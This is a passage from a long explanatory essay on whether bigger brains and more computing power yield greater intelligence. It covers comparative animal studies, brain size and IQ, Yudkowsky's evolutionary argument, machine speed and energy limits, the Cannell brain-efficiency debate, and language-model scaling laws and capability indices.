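In 2014, MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including non-primates, on two tasks described in *The comparative science of “self-control”*. In one, the animal learned that food was always in a certain place and then watched the experimenter move it. It failed if it searched the old place. In the other, it learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder to get food, and the experimenter then swapped in a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the cylinder. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, while the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly.

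Most of this pattern comes from monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* points out that MacLean and colleagues found a significant link between brain size and score in that group but not in other mammals. When it reanalysed the task with the moved food, only monkeys and apes did better than chance. But the reanalysis included only three species of bird and could easily have missed a modest ability in the other animals.

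Carnivores gave almost the opposite result to Deaner's primates. In several North American zoos, researchers gave 140 animals from 39 species steel-mesh puzzle boxes with food inside, using larger boxes for larger animals. Forty-nine animals opened the box. Species with large brains for their body weight did better, but brain volume did not reliably predict success unless the analysis accounted for body weight. Species that live in larger groups were no more successful.

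The carnivore result is not very robust. Bears and members of the dog family had almost the same relative brain size on average, yet nine of 13 bears opened the box and only six of 25 animals in the dog family did. When the researchers counted only the first three attempts by animals that had at least three, the effect of brain size fell just short of statistical significance. Neuron counts don't explain the results any better. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* reports that dogs have more cortical neurons than carnivores with larger brains, and if the same is true of their wild relatives, the dog family should have done well.

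Birds provide the clearest evidence that we can't judge an animal's intelligence by the weight of its brain. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds can hold back an unhelpful movement as well as great apes can, although their brains are far smaller. This is probably because the birds have a similar number of neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds roughly to our cortex. Szabó and Exnerová (2026) note in *To pull or push?* that some birds outperform primates on certain tasks.

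Brain size still seems to matter among birds that are fairly closely related. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested songbirds and their relatives in captivity. Species with larger brains solved more problems, whether or not the analysis corrected for body size. Birdwatchers and scientists had also reported new feeding techniques in the wild more often for the species that solved more problems, so the tests probably measured something useful outside the laboratory.

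It is hard to say whether absolute or relative brain size is the better measure. According to *Whatever you want*, body size accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates, leaving little for relative size to explain, and inconsistent results are normal in this field. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* doubts that either measure is enough by itself. Size seems to predict ability best within a group such as primates or songbirds, whose members have similarly built brains. For machines, the equivalent would be comparing large and small versions of the same design, not a computer and a brain.

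### Do the tests measure general ability?

Success or failure at one task can be a poor guide to an animal's wider abilities. A bear that opens a puzzle box may simply be good at opening boxes. Parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which takes considerable self-control, yet they did badly at the much simpler cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises the possibility that the task is at fault. *The comparative science of "self-control"* similarly argues that MacLean and colleagues' tasks measured one form of inhibition and so reveal little about how self-control in general evolved.

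Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence that animals have a general ability. The alternative is that an animal's mind is a collection of modules, each of which evolved to solve one recurring problem and can't help with any other. For example, a digging wasp measures the hole where it will leave its larva in a series of actions that looks intelligent, but if something interrupts the wasp, it has to start again from the beginning. A species could have a large brain full of such modules and still be unable to cope with anything new.

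To tell the two apart, researchers can give animals of one species many different tasks and check whether those that do well on one also tend to do well on the others, as people do on mental tests. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) did this with cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*. Burkart and colleagues conclude that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. But they warn that a common factor in test scores is not necessarily the ability to reason and adapt, and that researchers have checked this much less thoroughly in primates than in rodents.

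They also argue that modules and general intelligence can coexist. People and animals can learn a skill slowly and practise it until it becomes automatic, so what looks like a built-in module may be a product of general intelligence. If so, an animal with many specialised skills may still have a general ability.

Other comparative psychologists think researchers should focus less on intelligence and whole brains, and more on linking particular skills to particular brain structures. This would probably give clearer results, but it would not tell us whether animals with bigger brains are better at solving unfamiliar problems. Deaner's analysis is the most relevant evidence on that question because it covers so many kinds of problem. An animal might fail one test because it dislikes the food or can't grip the apparatus, but this is unlikely to explain why the same groups did worse across nine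 kinds of problem. However, the analysis supports only a general difference between groups of primates, and these groups differ in much more than brain size.

### Brain size and IQ in people

Comparing people avoids some of these problems, because they belong to one species and can take the same tests. Burkart and colleagues list brain size among the physical features associated with a high g factor. They also cite work by Pietschnig and colleagues to support the view that g depends on the whole brain rather than on one part.

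Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3, so brain size accounts for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in IQ between people. IQ scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 15 points. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should have an IQ about 4.5 points (0.3 × 15) above average. If two people's brains differ by that much, the one with the larger brain will have the higher IQ about 59% of the time.

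The correlation between brain size and IQ doesn't prove that larger brains cause higher IQ. Yudkowsky mentions childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites, either of which could affect both. Researchers can partly address this by comparing siblings, who usually grow up in the same home and eat similar food. If the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ, their shared background can't be the reason, although an illness that only one of them had still could be.

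Suppose, to be generous to the argument from brain size, that the whole correlation is causal and that one standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. Someone with a brain 25% larger than average would then gain about 11 IQ points, which is a useful advantage but not superintelligence. Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that people with brains that large already exist and aren't superintelligent. He adds that John von Neumann did far more than twice as much scientific work as an average person of his time, apparently without a brain even twice the average size, so other differences between brains must matter a great deal.

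We can't work out from these figures what a brain ten times larger would do. Here are two ways to extend the trend:

- If every extra 10% of the *average* brain adds 4.5 points, a brain ten times the average size gains 405 points.
- If every 10% increase on the *previous* size adds 4.5 points, it gains about 109 points.

For a brain 25% larger than average, the two rules predict gains of 11.3 and 10.5 IQ points. No study of people could reliably detect so small a difference, but at ten times the average size the predictions are almost 300 points apart. The gains might also stop at twice the average size, and data from human brains would not show it. IQ is also a poor scale for this purpose, because scores hundreds of points above any yet recorded have no clear meaning.

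A brain ten times larger would also need a different layout, because its connections and signal delays would be longer. We can learn from ordinary differences in brain size how small changes affect a design that already works. This is a little like finding that slightly taller people run slightly faster, which wouldn't let us predict how fast a person 18 metres tall could run.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

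Evolution has produced larger changes in size. Yudkowsky says the human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while Wnuk says three. Whichever is right, Yudkowsky thinks the growth is evidence about the returns on brain size.

Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would be of little use, or if extra neurons would add little thinking, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Similarly, if your rooms are already as bright as you want, more efficient bulbs will reduce your spending on lighting. But cheaper light can also lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Our ancestors' brains grew as their neural algorithms improved, so he concludes that extra intelligence was still helping them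 to leave descendants and extra neurons were still adding to their intelligence.

We can test this with a simple model. In it, a brain's effective size is its number of neurons multiplied by the work each neuron does, and every neuron uses the same amount of energy. Natural selection leads to the number of neurons that gives the greatest benefit after subtracting the burden of their energy use. The table shows the change in that number under three assumptions about how benefit grows with effective size.

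| How benefit grows with effective size | If each neuron does twice the work | If each neuron costs half as much |
|---|---|---|
| It levels off (1 − 1/size) | Brain shrinks by 29% | Brain grows by 41% |
| Each doubling adds the same amount (logarithm) | No change | Brain doubles |
| It grows with the square root of size | Brain doubles | Brain quadruples |

The middle column supports Yudkowsky. If better algorithms simply let each neuron do more, brains would grow only if the returns were better than logarithmic. Returns that good would give some reason to think that adding hardware could make a machine more intelligent.

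In the right-hand column, however, brains grow in every case, even if the benefit is levelling off. Our ancestors' food supply improved over the same period, which made neurons easier to sustain. Their brains could therefore have grown without better algorithms and with poor returns on size. A new ability such as language could also have made any given amount of intelligence more valuable. If the benefit of a brain of any given size quadruples, the best size also quadruples, even with logarithmic returns. So the growth of our ancestors' brains shows that extra neurons were worth having, but not that the returns were good.

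The benefit in this model is also reproductive success rather than intelligence, which further limits what we can infer from the growth of our ancestors' brains. If our ancestors mainly had to outwit each other, someone very slightly more intelligent than the neighbours might have had many more children. Evolution would then favour a much larger brain even if it brought only a tiny gain in intelligence, and would do so again once the neighbours had caught up.

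Yudkowsky claims only that we can infer very little from the evidence about the size of the returns on larger brains. He calls brain size "a kind of cognitive investment about which I think I know relatively little". His firmest conclusion is that getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not require a brain a hundred times larger. This is evidence against the view that each further step in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, at least when the algorithms can improve as well.

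### Was it size or algorithms?

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms. He argues that an organ's size can change quickly when natural selection strongly favours the change, so if an *Australopithecus* brain had only needed to become four times larger to produce human intelligence, our ancestors would probably have evolved that intelligence much sooner than they did.

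The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the estimates of feeding time and neuron numbers in the previous section, thinks brain size matters much more. On her account, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its weight, and its cerebral cortex is no larger than expected. She thinks we stand out only because we have the largest brain of this compact kind, and so the most cortical neurons.

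Her account suggests a reply to Yudkowsky's point about speed. Selection changes an organ quickly only if the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, and a larger brain required more food every day and a longer childhood. Even if our ancestors needed only a larger brain to become more intelligent, their brains might have grown slowly because they had to find a better diet first.

But neuron counts can't show that size was enough, because they measure how much material a brain has and not how it is connected. Similarly, two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. A chimpanzee with a brain enlarged to 86 billion neurons might or might not be able to learn a language, and nobody can do the experiment. Human achievements don't settle the question either, because they also depend on knowledge that people have built up over many generations.

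The two explanations are partly compatible, because size and algorithms can make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to paying a million dollars to make all of a company's processes 1% better, which would be a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a slightly better algorithm is more useful in a large brain than in a small one, and he thinks human-level intelligence would have been much harder to evolve in animals with spider-sized brains. If this is right, no fixed share of human intelligence is due to size, and the gain from making a machine larger will depend on the algorithms it runs.

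## Which limits on brains do machines escape, and which remain?

Machines escape the limits set by the birth canal and long hours of foraging, and even living neurons might escape them. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 online debate, imagines brains in vats, cooled by chilled liquid and far larger than anyone could have carried around the savannah. Jacob Cannell, whose work the debate was about, replied that such brains would take too long to train. Energy use, heat and signal delay are harder to escape because every physical computer has them.

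The largest machines are already much larger than brains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, had a power capacity of 946 megawatts.

| | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | Usually 100–200 spikes at most | 1–2 billion clock cycles |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second |
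| Volume | About 1.3 litres | A building or more |
| Power | 20 watts | Up to 946 megawatts at one site |
| Memory | About 60 terabytes | Grows with the number of chips |
| Copying | Impossible at present | Takes minutes |

The figure for the brain's memory is rough. It assumes a hundred trillion synapses that each store about 5 bits. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* takes the 5-bit estimate from measurements of synapses in the hippocampus. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second could copy that much data in about 20 minutes, whereas people have to pass on an education by teaching it.

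### Could a machine think 10,000 times faster?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They base this on how fast transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, operate compared with neurons. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons, they say, fire about 100 times a second. If doing the work of one neuron firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a chip can do that work a million times a second, or 10,000 times as often as the fastest neurons fire.

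Yudkowsky and Soares intend the thousand operations as a generous allowance. They suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of each neuron, and that the strength of a spike changes 1,000 times along its path, with each change depending on the one before. In the simplest model, where each neuron is either firing or not, fixed circuits could update the whole pattern at the full speed of the transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for more operations because real spikes vary in strength and fade at different rates, and because a brain with fixed circuits couldn't learn.

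The result is not very sensitive to how fast neurons fire. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky put a typical neuron's maximum at about 200 spikes a second, which would reduce the machine's speed advantage to a factor of 5,000. A few rare types, such as those bats use to echolocate, reach 1,000, but a machine would still be 1,000 times faster.

The calculation also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no consensus on how much work this is, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further operations in a row. A thousand more would halve the advantage again.

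A more serious assumption is that every neuron has its own circuits, all working at once. At 200 transistors each, 86 billion neurons would need 17 trillion transistors, not counting those for the hundred trillion synapses. Nobody has built such a machine. Today's AI chips instead keep the network in memory and use the same arithmetic circuits for each part in turn.

AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Cannell estimates that a single GPU from 2021 had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. A developer would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs to store the network. Together, they could run 1,000 copies of it at the brain's speed, but not necessarily one copy 1,000 times faster.

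A GPU is much better at running many copies of a neural network than at running one very fast copy, because it has to fetch the strength of each connection from memory before using it. Suppose a GPU stores 100 gigabytes of these numbers and can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. Reading them all once takes 25 milliseconds, so a single copy can take at most 40 complete steps a second, however fast the arithmetic circuits are. But once the GPU has fetched a number, it can use it for many copies with little further delay.

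A synapse doesn't have this problem, because it stores its strength and does its calculation in the same place. Engineers could also put memory next to the arithmetic circuits, but the fastest memory on a chip holds very little, so the network would have to spread over many more chips. Cannell argues that for a given energy budget, a huge memory with a slow clock is more powerful than a small memory with a fast one. He still accepts that machines could think faster than people, and in the 2023 debate he called faster thought "the whole advantage of silicon AI", though it would use an enormous amount of energy.

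Yudkowsky has another argument for speed. Under neuroscientists' "100-step rule", anything a brain does on the timescale of perception, such as recognising a face, can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a great deal in parallel. A fast machine can do 1,000 parallel steps one after another, but 1,000 slow processors can't generally speed up a chain of 1,000 steps in which each depends on the last. So for some tasks, a machine might need far fewer operations in total than a brain does.

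This is true, but it helps only with tasks that contain long chains of reasoning or calculation, and nobody knows how much of human thinking would benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares present their figure of 10,000 as an illustration of what physics permits, and it is reasonable for that purpose, but it isn't an estimate of how fast a brain-sized network would run on today's chips.

### One large mind or many copies?

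Signals also travel faster in machines. At 10 metres a second, a signal in an axon takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain 10 centimetres wide. A signal in a cable travels at about 200 million metres a second, so it crosses a 100-metre building in 0.5 microseconds, a 20,000th of the time.

Relative to its own speed, though, the building is less tightly joined than the brain. A neuron that fires 100 times a second fires about once while a signal crosses the brain, whereas a 2-gigahertz chip goes through 1,000 cycles while a signal crosses the building. *Brain Efficiency* points out that the fastest signals travel about 10 centimetres per spike in a brain and about the same distance per clock cycle in a computer. A computer that ran at full speed and was as tightly joined as a brain would therefore be about the size of a brain.

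Whether this is a problem depends on how fast we want the machine to think. Bostrom's computer the size of a dwarf planet allows 10 milliseconds for a signal and a reply, which is suited to the speed of a human brain. A machine that thinks 100 times faster has a hundredth of the time to exchange the same signals, so it can be only a hundredth as wide. The table applies this rule to signals in cables. The last column shows how much power a network the size of one brain would need if each operation used as much energy as it does in a brain.

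| Speed of thought compared with a person | Time for a signal and reply | Greatest width | Power for one brain-sized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 20 watts |
| 100 times | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 km | 2 kilowatts |
| 10,000 times | 1 microsecond | 100 m | 200 kilowatts |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 nanoseconds | 1 m | 20 megawatts |

A computer running at 10,000 times human speed could therefore be no larger than a building, rather than a dwarf planet. In practice it would have to be smaller still, because signals between chips also pass through switches, and long messages take time to send. A proponent of the argument from brain size can't assume that a machine could combine the greatest possible size with the greatest possible speed. Muehlhauser's city-sized computer would either have to think more slowly than a smaller one or, like a large brain, do most of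 its work in modules that rarely need to communicate.

Separate copies of a model avoid most of these delays because they can work on different problems and exchange only occasional messages. It hardly matters if they are on different continents. Data centres are therefore well suited to running many similar minds, which is different from running one larger mind.

Training a single model is harder to spread out, because all the chips are adjusting the same set of parameters. The developer gives different examples to different groups of chips. Each group calculates its own adjustments, and the groups have to combine them before the next step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each takes up 810 gigabytes. Sending that over one link at 50 gigabytes a second would take about 16 seconds at every step, so developers divide the traffic among thousands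 of links.

Even then, each added chip speeds up training by less than the one before. Suppose each step takes 8 seconds of calculation and 1 second of communication. Ten times as many chips might cut the calculation to 0.8 seconds. If the communication still takes 1 second, the step falls from 9 seconds to 1.8, so training is only five times faster.

Developers can reduce the delay by sending some results while the chips are still calculating others, or by using more examples in each step so that the chips communicate less often. But each step starts from the result of the previous one, and beyond a certain number, further examples barely change the direction of the adjustment to the model.

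### The least energy a computer can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always produces some heat. Imagine a box with a partition in the middle and a single gas molecule inside. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, we have to make sure the molecule ends up on the left wherever it started.

One way to do this is to remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half of the box. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so we have to do work to push it. The average pressure on the piston is kT/V, where T is the temperature in kelvins, V is the volume open to the molecule and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume falls from V₀ to V₀/2 gives:

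work = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀ = kT ln 2

All of this energy leaves the box as heat. No other method can release less, because reducing two possible states to one lowers the entropy of the box by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

At 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A 20-watt brain uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most:

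20 ÷ (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

This is an upper limit, and the brain may compute far less. Joe Carlsmith used such a limit as one of four ways to estimate the brain's computing power in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, he concludes that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second are more likely than not enough to match what a human brain can do. The physicist Jared Kaplan, whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, compared using Landauer's principle this way to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still thought the limit was a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes.

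### How efficient is the brain?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because neurons have to pump a huge number of ions between spikes. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that helps cells store energy and may be close to 100% efficient. The enzyme has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve, much longer than general intelligence has.

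Cannell disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he rounds the claimed gap up to a factor of a million. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a computer of its size. He gives three reasons why a real computer needs far more energy than Landauer's minimum.

1. **Reliability.** The minimum at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts, a unit suited to single particles. Cannell says that a switch using so little energy would be wrong almost half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt.
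2. **Multiplication.** He thinks a synapse does more than switch on and off. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, and if it represents numbers by amounts of charge, it needs many charged particles to keep the noise down. He estimates about 6,000 electronvolts for a multiplication with 8-bit precision. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, this comes to roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.
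3. **Wiring.** He treats a wire as a chain of tiny elements, each about a nanometre long, and each using up to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. For all the brain's fibres together, at about 10 bits a second, he gets roughly another watt.

Cannell's total of one or two watts is fairly close to what the brain uses. But in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replies that none of these three amounts is a thermodynamic limit. When erasing even a very reliable bit, a computer could in principle recover most of the energy that represents it. It could also multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally, which requires a minimum energy of less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 19,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

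DaemonicSigil also argues that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever set it moving could recover the energy by slowing it down. On Earth, superconducting wires and light can carry signals with very little loss. Cannell answered that superconductors are impractical and that light has too long a wavelength for the tiny connections within a chip. He said his limits apply only to conventional, irreversible computers, which are the kind people now know how to build. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed them.

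The two sides were partly arguing about different limits. When another commenter objected that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" was a misleading way to describe a limit on conventional engineering, Cannell agreed that he should be more careful, but maintained that reversible computers may never be practical. The physicist David Wolpert gives this view some support in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), saying that his colleagues regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter.

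Even for conventional computers, Cannell's estimate is doubtful. In the 2023 debate, a commenter asked how a brain could be near any such limit when it uses about 10,000 molecules to transmit a single spike across a synapse, and then has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a connection strength and adjusts it during learning, which takes far more energy than a simple switch. The commenter was not persuaded that this explained why so many molecules were needed. The reply explains why a synapse that works by counting particles needs a lot of them, but not why an efficient computer would have to multiply by counting particles.

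The contest's organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman on the subject, had once given a talk on Cannell's view. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he writes that the debate made him much more sceptical of it and that Cannell's model of wires is probably invalid. One prize-winning entry analysed an ordinary coaxial cable that seemed to lose less energy than the model allows. Steven Byrnes, another winner, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that Cannell is also wrong about the wiring on chips.

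Physicists outside the contest differ on how efficient the brain is. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and points out that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Wolpert thinks the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has made it highly efficient. They could both be right, because evolution could only improve designs made from living cells.

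Any single figure for the brain's efficiency is also problematic. A commenter on the prize announcement points out that we can measure a computer's floating-point operations by giving it a million pairs of numbers and checking that it multiplies them. We can't give a brain a million synaptic operations to perform. The brain would do terribly against a chip at exact multiplication, but we wouldn't learn from that which uses less energy to write a good essay.

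The brain is probably a very good computer for one that runs on 20 watts, and nobody has shown that it is close to what physics allows. Its efficiency matters to Cannell and Yudkowsky's disagreement about how quickly AI could improve itself. If the brain were a million times less efficient than a practical computer could be, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines matched it. If it is near the practical limit, most of the easy gains will be gone by the time machines match it.

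The argument from brain size depends much less on who is right, because a machine doesn't have to be efficient to be powerful. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts available, enough to power about 47 million human brains. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized artificial mind would need about 1 kilowatt if a thousand such minds shared the same GPUs, and conceded in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that this didn't matter much economically. At that rate, the site could run about 946,000 minds. If each needed 20 kilowatts, or 1,000 times as much as a brain, it could still run about 47,000. These figures cover only the power supply, and nobody yet knows how to write software that would run a human-level mind on a kilowatt.

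### What still limits machines

Electricity is cheap compared with human work. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, even a 20-kilowatt mind would use $2 of electricity an hour. One commenter in the 2023 debate used a similar comparison to argue that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power for them.

The supply of chips seems to have been the tighter limit at the time. Cannell estimated that Nvidia produced a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year in 2023. If each chip needs 1 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 946 megawatts can power about 470,000 to 950,000 of them. A single data centre in 2026 may therefore have room for more high-end chips than Cannell estimated Nvidia made in a year. The limit on chips can rise quickly, but only as fast as companies can build factories and buy the chips.

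The chips also cost much more than the power. Half a million chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $15 billion, while running the site for a year would use about $830 million of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine ten times larger would cost roughly ten times as much, so an organisation will build one only if it expects the machine to be worth the money. Brains evolved under a similar trade-off, but a company's budget can grow much faster.

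Power is also harder to get in one place than you would expect from its price. A 946-megawatt site needs roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and power lines that can carry it. Global supply is limited too. Cannell puts global power production at less than 5 terawatts, which would support at most 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each, even if nothing else used any power.

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Removing 946 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporating water would take about 34,000 tonnes of water a day. Other methods use less water but need more equipment or electricity. *Brain Efficiency* says that GPUs produce so much heat for their size that they have to be thin and flat, with large heatsinks and fans. If engineers halve the size of a chip's features, they can fit four times as many transistors on it but at most twice as many wires to memory elsewhere.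 Wiring therefore limits machines too, even though they don't have to fit inside a skull.

Cannell also argues that transistors can't shrink much further. He estimates that GPUs from 2021 had room for perhaps another hundredfold increase in transistor density, but less than a tenfold improvement in energy use. The estimate relies on the same model of wiring that his critics reject, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if he is roughly right, building larger machines will increasingly require more chips and more power rather than better chips.

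More hardware doesn't automatically give a machine more to learn from, and the supply of human writing is limited. Developers can have models generate examples or practise on problems whose answers a program can check, as chess programs do when they play against themselves. This works less well when the answer has to come from the physical world. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would have to wait the equivalent of more than 1,100 years for the result of a six-week experiment.

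## Does more computing power make AI systems more capable across domains?

AI developers routinely train the same design of model at several sizes, which biologists can't do with brains. The results support part of the argument from brain size, because larger models of one design are usually more capable. But each increase in size tends to add less than the one before. Much of the progress since 2023 also came from better data and training methods, and from letting models work longer on each answer. The clearest gains are in programming and mathematics.

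### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers measure its prediction error, or loss, by averaging −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln(p) is 0.69 for a token that the model gave a 50% chance and 4.6 for one that it gave a 1% chance.

A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

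L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- **L** is the loss.
- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- **A ÷ N^α** is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- **B ÷ D^β** is the extra loss that comes from limited training.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34. Ten times the parameters therefore cuts the part of the loss that depends on size by 54% (10^−0.34 ≈ 0.46). Another tenfold increase cuts what remains by 54%, so a model 100 times larger has 79% less of this loss.

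The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and found that the formula with those constants fitted them badly. The program that estimated the constants had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had also rounded one exponent too much. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods gave about 20. With corrected constants, the formula also gives about 20. The new exponents are 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, and the floor is 1.82.

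We can use the corrected constants to compare a model the size of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, with two larger models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

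If developers enlarge the model but not the training data, the loss from limited data stays at 0.075 regardless of model size, so larger models also need more data.

Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so the formula also gives the compute needed for an improvement. If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, both sources of loss above the floor shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β), or about −0.18. Halving that loss therefore takes about 50 times the compute.

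We shouldn't trust this figure too far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

### Why prediction error is not the same as ability

Before 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, earlier research had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should each increase about 3.2-fold.

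For a given amount of training compute, a larger model can be less capable than a smaller one trained on more text. The language model Chinchilla was a test of this. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as an earlier model called Gopher, but used about the same training compute because it learned from more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

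The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla was clearly more capable, but the difference in loss is small because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens test little more than grammar and common phrases. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model improves from assigning the right answer a probability of 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.002.

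A model's loss can fall without the model becoming more capable across domains. A model that memorises more football results will have a lower loss on sports pages, but it won't be any better at chemistry. According to the scaling law, a larger model will be better at predicting the kind of text it was trained on, but we need other tests to find out which abilities improve.

### Capability indices

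Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. This helps because most benchmarks distinguish between models for only a few years.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how this can work for an index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, one extra unit of ability raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% on a medium question, but only from 1% to 2.7% on a very hard one. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do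 on the ECI.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The highest score in the data is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives a more recent record of 174, but it puts GPT-4 at 122, so we shouldn't add its figure to Epoch's series.

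Compute has grown fivefold a year over the same period, according to Globaia. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these figures include spending on running models as well as training them. The fact that scores and compute rose together doesn't show that one caused the other, because developers also changed much else.

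### How much does size add?

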